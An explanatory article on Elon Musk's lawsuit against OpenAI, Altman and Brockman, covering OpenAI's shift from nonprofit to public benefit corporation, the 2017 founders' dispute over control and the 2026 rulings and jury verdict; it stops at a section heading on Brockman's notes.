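# OpenAI's rebuttal of Elon Musk's lawsuit and the 2026 jury trial

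## The parties, OpenAI's changing structure and the lawsuit up to 2026

Elon Musk filed Musk v. Altman in August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He sued the artificial intelligence company OpenAI and two of his co-founders there, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and later added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, as a defendant. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that Altman and Brockman took the money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, then used what it paid for to build a business that enriched them and Microsoft. OpenAI denied that the gifts carried any such condition and attributed the suit to Musk's interest in a competitor.

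On 15 January 2026 the judge in the case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused OpenAI's request to end it (number 4:24-cv-04722) without a trial, in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026; "the January ruling"). She set a jury trial for late April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. On 16 January Musk's lawyers asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion, and OpenAI published a post, "The truth Elon left out", which accused him of quoting the evidence selectively. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged him.

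### The people

OpenAI's founders included Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher. When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself to the public, Musk and Altman were its co-chairs and Sutskever was its research director. Brockman was chief technology officer, the post he had previously held at the payments company Stripe. Altman later became chief executive and Brockman president, and both still held those posts when the trial opened. Sutskever took part in the 2017 talks that led to the dispute, but Musk did not sue him.

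Musk left the board in February 2018, after the four failed to agree on who would control a for-profit OpenAI. In March 2023 he started xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

Shivon Zilis worked for Musk in 2017 and passed messages between him and the other founders. She sat on the nonprofit's board from March 2019 to March 2023. She has children with Musk, which became public only in 2022. In November 2024 she joined his suit as a plaintiff.

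Gonzalez Rogers, whom President Obama appointed in 2011, had already tried a large technology dispute between Apple and the games company Epic. At a hearing, she summed up Musk's case as "billionaires vs. billionaires" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*).

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI, Inc. began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) quotes its founding papers, which committed it to exclusively charitable or educational purposes and ruled out "the private gain of any person". Its specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The papers said that the technology would benefit the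 public and that the corporation would "seek to open source" it "when applicable". This wording weakened the open-source promise, which matters because Musk would later testify that he gave on the condition that OpenAI remain both a nonprofit and open source.

In its public announcement, OpenAI said it aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk and other backers had pledged $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. OpenAI had received about $133 million by 2021, according to its tax filings.

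By 2017 the founders had concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would take far more money than donors would give. They discussed several for-profit arrangements that year but settled on none. On 11 March 2019, a year after Musk's departure, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership it called a "capped-profit" company.

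Investors and employees held stakes in the partnership, much as in a startup, but each could earn only up to a set maximum. For the first investors, the maximum was 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything the stake earned beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Zilis was on the board on the day of the announcement.

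The details of what the nonprofit handed over came out only through the lawsuit. An OpenAI representative testified that it had moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed, and all its employees, to the for-profit side. The same witness put the partnership's profit cap "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after the partnership had reached that cap. The 2019 announcement gave the multiple of 100 but no total. It disclosed that the partnership now employed most of the staff but mentioned no transfer of intellectual property. In the January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had given Musk the specifics of the cap or told him how much the nonprofit had transferred. Musk relies heavily on that gap in disclosure to answer the charge that he sued too late.

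OpenAI Global, LLC replaced the partnership in 2023, when Microsoft made its largest investment. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a further restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

The for-profit arm is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. (The founders called this a "b-corp" in their 2017 notes and emails.) The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the new company at closing, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%, which OpenAI and Microsoft valued at about $135 billion. Employees, former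 employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

OpenAI removed the caps on profit. Under the 2019 design, the nonprofit was last to be paid but had a claim to everything above the caps, which was worth nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. The nonprofit now holds ordinary stock, which gains value from the first dollar, but it shares the profits that would have exceeded the caps with the other shareholders. Whether that was a good exchange for the charity depends on how likely one thinks such profits are. OpenAI argued for the caps in 2019 on the grounds that success would create far more value than it owed to investors.

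The Foundation formally kept control of OpenAI Group. It appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, but at the outset all but one of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

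### What Musk gave

Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million in rent on its offices from September 2016 to September 2020. In the January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers put the total at approximately $38 million. These figures imply that he did not make the $5 million payment every quarter, since eight payments would total $40 million before any rent. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly payments, which is consistent with the argument by OpenAI's lawyers that Musk stopped making them after he grew suspicious in 2017. He paid a little under $10 million more for the offices after he left the board. He made his last payment on 14 September 2020, almost four years before he filed the federal suit.

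Other accounts of the case give $44 million or $45 million. Both figures come from Musk's side. His complaint claimed more than $44 million in cash, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and his lawyer cited about $45 million at a hearing (Fortune, 2025). In her March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers called gifts of "$44+ million" undisputed, but the two sides had not yet exchanged evidence. In her January 2026 order, she cited financial records for the $38 million figure, which makes it the better supported one. She did not explain the $6 million difference in either order, and it remains unaccounted for.

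Musk's money reached OpenAI indirectly. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, accepting donations for it while it waited for its own tax exemption. After OpenAI had its exemption, he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The sponsor of such a fund owns the donated money, and the donor may only advise where it goes. OpenAI later argued that by giving this way, Musk had given up any right to sue over the money.

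Nobody drew up a contract for Musk's gifts. Gonzalez Rogers noted in March 2025 that there was no gift document with terms and conditions, only emails. At the hearing she had remarked that it was "a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake". Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that Musk and Altman had been very close at the time and that the relationship was "built on trust". Musk's later claims about the terms of his gifts therefore had to rest on correspondence, the founding papers and people's memories.

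### The suits of 2024 and 2025

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in a state court in San Francisco, for breach of what he called OpenAI's founding agreement. He withdrew that suit in June. On 5 August he filed a new one in federal court, which relied less on the agreement and more on claims of fraud. In October, OpenAI's lawyers asked the court to dismiss it. In a passage that Fortune (2024) quoted, they described "the carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'" stuffed with allegations of fraud, racketeering and false advertising.

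Musk expanded the case in November with a new complaint of 107 pages and 26 claims. It added Zilis and xAI as plaintiffs, and new defendants including Microsoft and Reid Hoffman, an investor who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps things as they are until trial. To get one, a plaintiff has to persuade the judge, with the limited evidence available early in a case, that he will probably win and that he will otherwise suffer harm before trial that money cannot repair.

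Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025 and did not consider most of what he sought a close call. xAI claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had organized a boycott by telling investors not to fund rivals, but it offered press reports and no sworn statements from investors. Musk complained about people serving on both companies' boards only after they had left. California law did not let him sue over alleged self-dealing by OpenAI's directors because he was no longer a member, director or officer of the nonprofit.

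The request to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit fared better. In the March 2025 order, the judge wrote that the emails were "highly suggestive" of a promise, but OpenAI had produced evidence that Musk once considered turning it into a for-profit. Whether his gifts had created a charitable trust was "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. In a letter of 10 February, Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets, and the judge thought this undermined his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm. Yet she accepted that the public suffers such harm when tax-subsidized donations pay for a nonprofit's conversion, and she offered an early trial on that one claim. She estimated that without the offer, the full case would not have been ready before 2027 or 2028.

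In April she split the litigation into two phases, with the dispute over the nonprofit in the first and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims in the second. OpenAI had countersued that month for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects, accusing Musk of a deliberate campaign to slow it down for his own benefit. The 2026 jury never heard these counterclaims because they belonged to the second phase.

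On 1 May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, narrowed the first phase of the case. She dismissed the express contract claim because scattered emails between 2015 and 2019 did not amount to a contract. She also dismissed the racketeering claims, though she gave Musk leave to replead them. She rejected the false advertising claim partly because Musk could hardly have been misled by OpenAI's founding announcement, which he had helped to write. The surviving claims against OpenAI were breach of an implied contract, breach of charitable trust, two forms of fraud, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when fairness requires its return. Microsoft still faced a claim that it had knowingly helped with the breach, and two lesser claims.

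Four days later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Toberoff said the same day that the suit would continue. In October Musk had to choose between his claims for implied contract and unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment.

### The attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its managers misuse its assets. American law leaves enforcement mainly to the state attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's mission statement defines those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". OpenAI answered to two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it operates.

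Musk had named Bonta as a defendant in November 2024 only because Bonta had not responded to a request to join as a plaintiff. Musk and Zilis also applied for relator status, which would have let them sue in the state's name. Bonta's office was already looking into OpenAI independently. The Markup (2025) reported in January that the office had asked the company how it intended to move assets out of the nonprofit.

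The California attorney general's office turned Musk down in April 2025, and OpenAI promptly notified the judge in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The state did not see how his action served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). The office also wrote that it appeared "that Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use", according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). A relator should as a rule have no personal stake, and the February bid made this objection hard to answer. In April 2026, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

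Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, after news of the planned conversion, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. On 28 October 2025 she issued a statement of no objection in return for commitments that cover more than who appoints the board. On questions of safety and security, directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, a second Foundation director also had to be independent of the company's board. On 27 October, Bonta signed his own agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which also depends on the nonprofit keeping control.

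These decisions helped OpenAI in public more than they could in court. The two officials with the clearest authority over its charitable assets had reviewed the new structure and allowed it, which weakened any suggestion that the nonprofit had been stripped of its assets. But the Delaware Department of Justice listed three concerns in its review: the primacy of the safety mission, the nonprofit's control, and fair treatment of the nonprofit in the 2025 transaction. The list did not include whether Altman and Brockman had misled a donor eight years earlier.

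### What the judge had to decide in January 2026

OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the four claims still standing against it in the first phase, and Microsoft asked for it on its three. A judge may grant summary judgment only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that could change the result and the law favors the side that asked. She must read the evidence in the way most favorable to the other side, here Musk. Gonzalez Rogers therefore denied OpenAI's motion on the ground that a reasonable jury could believe Musk, without saying whether she believed him herself. Microsoft won summary judgment on two claims and had to stand trial on the third.

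The central claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is property given for a specific charitable purpose, which the recipient is legally bound to serve. It requires a giver who meant to create it (the settlor), some property, and a charitable purpose. The settlor does not have to use the word "trust", so a set of emails could be enough. Whether a gift creates a trust depends largely on how specific its purpose is. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million for whatever it needs, that is an ordinary gift. If she gives the money to support medical research, she has created a trust, and the hospital may not spend it on anything else. OpenAI said Musk's money was an ordinary gift to support its general work. Musk said he had given it to a nonprofit, open-source laboratory on the understanding that it would remain one.

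Fortune (2026) reported that by the time the trial opened, the fraud claims were no longer part of the case and the allegations centered on charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Both allegations could support disgorgement, the remedy behind the enormous sums in the headlines. Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up what he gained, however small the claimant's loss, whereas ordinary damages only compensate the claimant for that loss. If a trustee borrows $100 from a trust without permission and turns it into $1,000, a court can order him to give up the whole $1,000. Returning Musk's gifts would have cost OpenAI about $38 million, but by seeking OpenAI's gains instead, his lawyers could ask for between 2,000 and 3,500 times as much.

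## The 2017 dispute over who would control OpenAI

Musk's claim that his gifts carried a condition depends heavily on what the four founders told one another between June 2017 and February 2018. They wrote a great deal down, so Gonzalez Rogers could treat most of the sequence as undisputed in the January ruling. Their conversations in meetings and on calls are harder to establish because the accounts come from people who later opposed each other in court.

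### Why donations looked too small

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit form from the start. When Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit in November 2015, Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. OpenAI (2024) published that email in December 2024, in a post arguing that Musk had wanted a for-profit all along. But in November 2015 Musk also suggested an independent charity that would keep any surplus revenue in its reserves, according to trial exhibits listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). By December 2016 he was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit form "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because it brought less urgency.

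The cost of computing created the pressure to change. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why small laboratories were losing ground. Until recently, a large cluster had let a laboratory run more experiments at once but not run any single experiment faster, so a university group could keep up with Google. New methods now let hundreds of processors work on one experiment, so a laboratory could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. Musk replied the next day that they should find the least expensive way to keep computing power from being a constraint.

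A month later Sutskever said he wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, to 5,000. That would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the following year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. OpenAI's tax return for 2017 listed about $33 million in revenue, mostly donations, so $10 billion was about 300 years of income at that rate.

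In its first public reply to Musk's lawsuit, in March 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the founders had realized they would need "billions of dollars per year". Sutskever had projected considerably less in July 2017, and the immediate need was even smaller. In his notes that November, Brockman estimated that OpenAI could use at most $150 million in 2018. The founders were looking for a new structure because of what they expected to spend several years later.

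All of them were open to a for-profit by the summer. On 13 July Brockman told Zilis about a meeting with Musk where they had discussed OpenAI's structure and a possible merger with Cerebras, an AI chip startup. Musk thought that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's AI plans as "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit that also built hardware in 2018, and later turn into a government project.

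On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". At trial he did not deny considering a for-profit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that he testified that the founders had discussed a subsidiary in which he would hold a majority.

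### Equity, the board and a city on Mars

Brockman testified that a meeting in August began warmly. Musk had recently given Teslas to some of the staff, and Sutskever had painted a picture of one as a present for him. The mood changed when they discussed how to divide the shares. Musk heard a proposal he disliked, said "I decline" and stood up, according to the Reuters report carried by GDN Online. According to Brockman, whose account also appears in Cyprus Mail (2026), Musk said that his business experience entitled him to a majority, that he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars, and that he would decide when to give up full control.

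The $80 billion figure is known only from the other founders' accounts. OpenAI published it in December 2024, saying that Musk made the remark on a call and also said he did not care about equity for himself. Brockman testified that Musk made the remark in a meeting. OpenAI has published emails to support many of its other claims about that autumn, but it cited no document for this one.

Zilis's August notes are a firmer record of the disagreement. She told Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, that Musk wanted control "to prevent this from going squirrely". On 28 August she sent Musk seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever had raised with her. Their one fixed condition was that no single person could have absolute control of AGI. They were willing to let Musk run the company at first, but wanted a guarantee that power would be spread more widely after two or three years,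 whatever happened to the other three founders in the meantime.

They also wanted Musk's control to depend on how much time he gave. He could have more of both or less of both, but not more control for less time. Brockman still leaned toward equal shares for the founders, which Zilis thought was wrong. She believed a deal was within reach if Musk worked on OpenAI for 5 to 10 hours a week and accepted some way of overruling him in extreme cases. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

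Musk was already holding back donations that the people he was bargaining with depended on. In late August, Birchall said he had not sent OpenAI the usual quarterly $5 million and asked Musk whether to keep waiting. Musk told him to. According to OpenAI, Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the gap. Musk later said he did not want to give free money to what might turn out to be someone else's startup.

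Talks resumed in September. In a text exchange on 4 September, Brockman and Zilis discussed Musk's insistence on a stake of 50% to 60%. OpenAI attributes the message with those figures to Zilis, which would make it close to an admission from Musk's side. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, attributes it to Brockman. Brockman seems more likely to have written it, because it continues an answer to a question Zilis had just asked.

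A draft share table from the same month makes authorship less important. Birchall sent the table to Musk as a more readable version of Sutskever and Brockman's proposal.

| Holder | Proposed share |
|---|---|
| Musk | 51.20% |
| Altman | 11.01% |
| Brockman | 11.01% |
| Sutskever | 11.01% |
| Remainder, including employees | 15.77% |

Each of the other founders would have held a little over a fifth as much as Musk. In August, Zilis had thought that Brockman and Sutskever would settle for slightly more than a tenth. They had improved their position, but they were now the ones proposing to give Musk a majority. The table is therefore evidence of what they were ready to concede as well as what he wanted. The founders never completed the deal. When Brockman sent a version of the table for approval, along with ideas about how much each founder could invest, Musk told them they were "pushing too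 hard". The table became an input to Musk's damages claim in 2026.

Musk described his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. The first investors, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three more seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 and perhaps 16 as new investors and independent directors joined. His four seats would give him a majority on a board of seven, a third of the votes on a board of 12 and a quarter on a board of 16. He called a quarter the least he would be comfortable with.

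At trial, Musk again said that he had expected his majority to shrink. He said he had wanted it at the start to make sure OpenAI went in the right direction, and because he was providing most of the capital, according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. Both sides thus accept that he asked for initial control, but they disagree about whether he would have given it up.

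Under the voting rules in Musk's email, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could keep someone out. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have stopped the board from growing and kept their majority indefinitely. The dilution he promised would therefore have required their consent. The other three founders would have had the same veto over Musk's candidates. Musk thought the point had little practical importance, since in his experience sensible boards hardly ever came down to a single vote.

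Altman testified that Musk had insisted on total control of any for-profit at the beginning, according to Tech Brew. The founders also asked what would happen to that control if Musk died. Musk said he had not thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Altman's account in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's January 2026 post *The truth Elon left out* says he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. The remark comes only from OpenAI's side, and Altman described it as an offhand answer to a question. Still, it suggests that Musk had no plan to hand power to anyone outside his family.

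Musk also texted Zilis and others that they should get going on the "OpenAI B Corp", as he had promised Brockman and Sutskever. On 15 September Birchall registered a for-profit public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI says he did so on Musk's instructions. The certificate of incorporation, which became a trial exhibit, is difficult to reconcile with any suggestion that Musk insisted on having only a nonprofit, but it does not show that he meant to close the charity. In a call that month he said that the nonprofit should continue in some form. The founders had still not agreed on who would run the new company when the talks collapsed on 20 September.

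### The objection and Musk's reply

On the afternoon of 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. Sutskever and Brockman had nearly committed to Musk's terms the day before. They wrote that they had been too afraid of losing him to raise their main concern, that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

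Sutskever and Brockman acknowledged that Musk had said he did not want such control. But he had also told them that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he admitted that he hated the job. This suggested to them that he would find it hard to give up power later, whatever he intended now. Musk had evidently told them that their freedom to leave would protect them. They answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so a threat to leave would lose its force. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could become an AGI dictator, and they did not want to create a structure that would let Musk become one.

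They also wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgment because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motive. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had made them less willing to challenge Musk over control, and wrote that Altman had "stood his ground" on that question when they had not. Their account partly supports Musk's testimony that Altman first backed Musk's proposal and then turned the other two against it, although the email does not mention any earlier support from Altman. Musk said at trial that he did not recall whether they had discussed who would be chief executive.

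The email is the best evidence of why the talks failed. It was written years before anyone sued and sent to the man it criticized, who could have corrected it. It objects to one person's power over a for-profit but not to having a for-profit.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them to "either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. Less than an hour later, he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

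Musk's lawsuit relies on the answers he received. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee they would not leave to do something else. Musk answered "Ok". That evening she reported that Altman was also happy to keep the nonprofit and keep supporting it.

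Musk had asked for a firm commitment. He got Altman's enthusiasm and a statement of what Brockman and Sutskever would like to do, but not yet a guarantee. Still, Musk had given the three men a choice between leaving and keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, and all of them had told him, directly or through Zilis, that they would stay. In the January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers described Brockman's message as an assurance.

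None of the three had found a way to pay for the choice. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations with a determined effort. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions, though he mentioned that Holden Karnofsky, a leader of the effective altruism movement who had disliked the idea of a for-profit, might contribute $100 million. All of these estimates were far below Sutskever's $10 billion. Altman also told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and would step away for ten days to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

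### The commitment Musk asked for in October

According to OpenAI's January post, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit on three conditions. He would get two more board seats, they would promise not to quit for a time, and they would sign a non-solicit, an agreement not to recruit colleagues to another venture. They considered the terms but did not accept them. They doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money, and Musk would have remained free to start a competitor.

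This account comes only from OpenAI, but the September emails make it plausible because they mention a guarantee and a non-solicit. It helps OpenAI's case because Musk would have known that he had asked for a binding promise and failed to get one. It is also awkward for the other founders, who kept working with Musk inside the nonprofit even though Brockman's November notes show that he and Sutskever would have preferred a for-profit.

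According to OpenAI, Musk had not ruled one out either. When the two asked whether a public benefit corporation with him was still possible, Zilis said he had told her it could be, but not for another six to nine months. Musk was also less strict about recruiting by his own companies. That October, he told a Neuralink co-founder that he had no problem with the co-founder pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff.

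In November, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to get further results as a nonprofit, and presented plans to raise more in donations. OpenAI says they also told him they would eventually need $10 billion, and that he thought this was impossible to raise.

### Tesla, a sale of digital coins and Musk's resignation

The published accounts give different dates for Musk's proposal that OpenAI join Tesla, partly because he made more than one. The earliest dates from autumn 2017. According to the January post, a few weeks after the October request Musk told the others it was a happy accident that the for-profit had not been created, because it could never have raised enough money. He then began pressing them to merge OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman's notes of 6 November, in which he wrote that he and Sutskever preferred the nonprofit to Tesla, support that timing. OpenAI had listed the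 proposal under January 2018 in its December 2024 post, though it also wrote that Musk made it after the negotiations broke down. He had offered an immediate budget of $1 billion, which would grow exponentially, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla.

The best-known phrase, that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", comes from an email that Andrej Karpathy sent to Musk just before midnight on 31 January 2018. Karpathy was a researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI the previous June to work on Tesla's self-driving software. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman about four hours later, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". In her January 2026 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers mistakenly attributed the phrase to Musk and placed it in the 2017 discussions.

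Karpathy argued that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind on its existing funding. DeepMind had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, excluding computing, and its parent company made roughly $20 billion in profit. If OpenAI kept publishing its research, Google could copy the results at scale. He thought becoming a for-profit would attract investors, but building a product from scratch would take time and distract the researchers. Tesla already had cars, onboard computers and a supply chain. If OpenAI's researchers could help Tesla achieve full self-driving, the revenue could pay for AI research on Google's scale.

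OpenAI also overstated what Musk wrote in his email of 31 January. In its December 2024 timeline, OpenAI wrote that Musk predicted certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla". Musk did write that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", but he named two ways to avoid this and thought they might do both. One was a major expansion of OpenAI, which he said would take a large increase in donations and a stronger board. The other was a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. He did not write that Tesla was the one path with any hope of matching Google until he had read Karpathy's reply.

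By then the founders had considered and abandoned another source of money, an initial coin offering, in which an organization creates and sells digital tokens to the public. Zilis later described the proposed offering as a way to sell computing in advance. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 to an offering that would raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and told the others that they had solved the long-term funding problem. The surviving emails only partly support this account. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had serious concerns and that he planned to consult the whole staff, and Musk replied "Absolutely". Ten days later Musk wrote that he had considered the idea and would not support it, because OpenAI would lose its credibility. Brockman replied that the others had been coming to the same view.

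If Musk did back the coin sale, it complicates both sides' accounts. He would have been endorsing another for-profit arm four months after telling the others to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI also does not report that he demanded control of this one, although control was supposedly his condition for supporting a for-profit.

In his reply of 31 January, Brockman listed several things OpenAI had to do to keep the moral high ground, including trying its best to remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers cited the line as a continuing representation to Musk. In the same email, Brockman told Musk that there was some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", and that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering.

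Musk left within three weeks. In February, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI to keep information flowing. Musk told her to stay "close and friendly" but said he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. Altman testified that Musk also offered him the chance to run an AI unit there. Wired's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that the offer felt to Altman like a "vague, lightweight threat" that Musk would crush OpenAI with or without him.

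Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February, and Gonzalez Rogers gave that as the date of his resignation. OpenAI (2025) dated it to the 21st in its motion for summary judgment. On 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and suggested a one-line resignation backdated to 20 February. The two sides agree that he left in February and promised to go on donating and advising. OpenAI adds that he told the staff he supported their efforts to find billions of dollars a year, though he did not expect them to succeed.

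Musk explained his departure in an email that November to Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the games company Valve. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could get the resources to be a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, and had decided to attempt it through Tesla. The Verge's summary includes no complaint about a for-profit. The email deserves more weight than what either side said after the lawsuit began, because Musk was writing privately to someone outside the dispute.

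### Defender of a charity, or disappointed owner

At trial Musk presented himself as defending OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He said he was open to a for-profit that would serve the charity, and that he wanted initial control to keep it honest. By his account, when the others rejected his terms, he told them to remain a nonprofit or leave, and they chose to remain. He testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during these negotiations. In closing arguments, his side said the two "stole a charity" by exploiting his early support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

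According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had wanted to turn OpenAI into a for-profit he could control, and that the other founders had refused to give any one person control. On this account, he objected to a for-profit only after learning he would not be in charge of it. Zvi Mowshowitz is highly critical of Altman's honesty, but in *OpenAI #16*, written shortly before the trial, he judged Altman's version of the break to be the more accurate one.

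The documents mostly support OpenAI on Musk's motives. He asked for a majority, had a for-profit company registered, and within minutes rejected the others' attempt to limit his power. The Tesla proposal is the hardest for him to explain because it would have placed a charity's researchers inside a public company he ran, and Sutskever and Brockman had already warned him in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission.

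But Musk's motive does not determine what he was owed, because a charitable trust would bind the recipients even if he would gladly have changed its terms to his own advantage. His email of 20 September gave the others a clear chance to say they still wanted a for-profit, and nobody said so in the replies he received over the following days.

The timing of Musk's gifts is a separate problem for him. Birchall had stopped the quarterly payments before Musk received those replies, and OpenAI's account implies that Birchall had not resumed them by November. Most of what Musk gave afterward was office rent. The September assurances could have persuaded him to keep paying the rent, but they cannot explain the larger sums he gave in 2016 and early 2017. He had to show that the founders had agreed on the purpose of that earlier money before the dispute began.

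## Greg Brockman's private notes as evidence

To show that the other founders had deceived him, Musk needed evidence of what they intended when they told him in September 2017 that they wanted to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. His best evidence was in private electronic notes Brockman kept that autumn. Musk calls them a diary, OpenAI calls them a journal, and Gonzalez Rogers called them personal files.

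Brockman's private notes mix different kinds of material. The entry for 6 November 2017 begins with minutes of a conversation, in which each remark is labelled with the speaker's name (Brockman is "gdb"). It then covers a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman's own worries, a talk with Zilis and a meeting with Musk. A stray line about policy gradients, a machine-learning technique, appears in the middle. A sentence in the notes may therefore be Brockman's settled view, a passing thought, a draft of something he planned to say, or someone else's opinion.

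### How the notes became evidence

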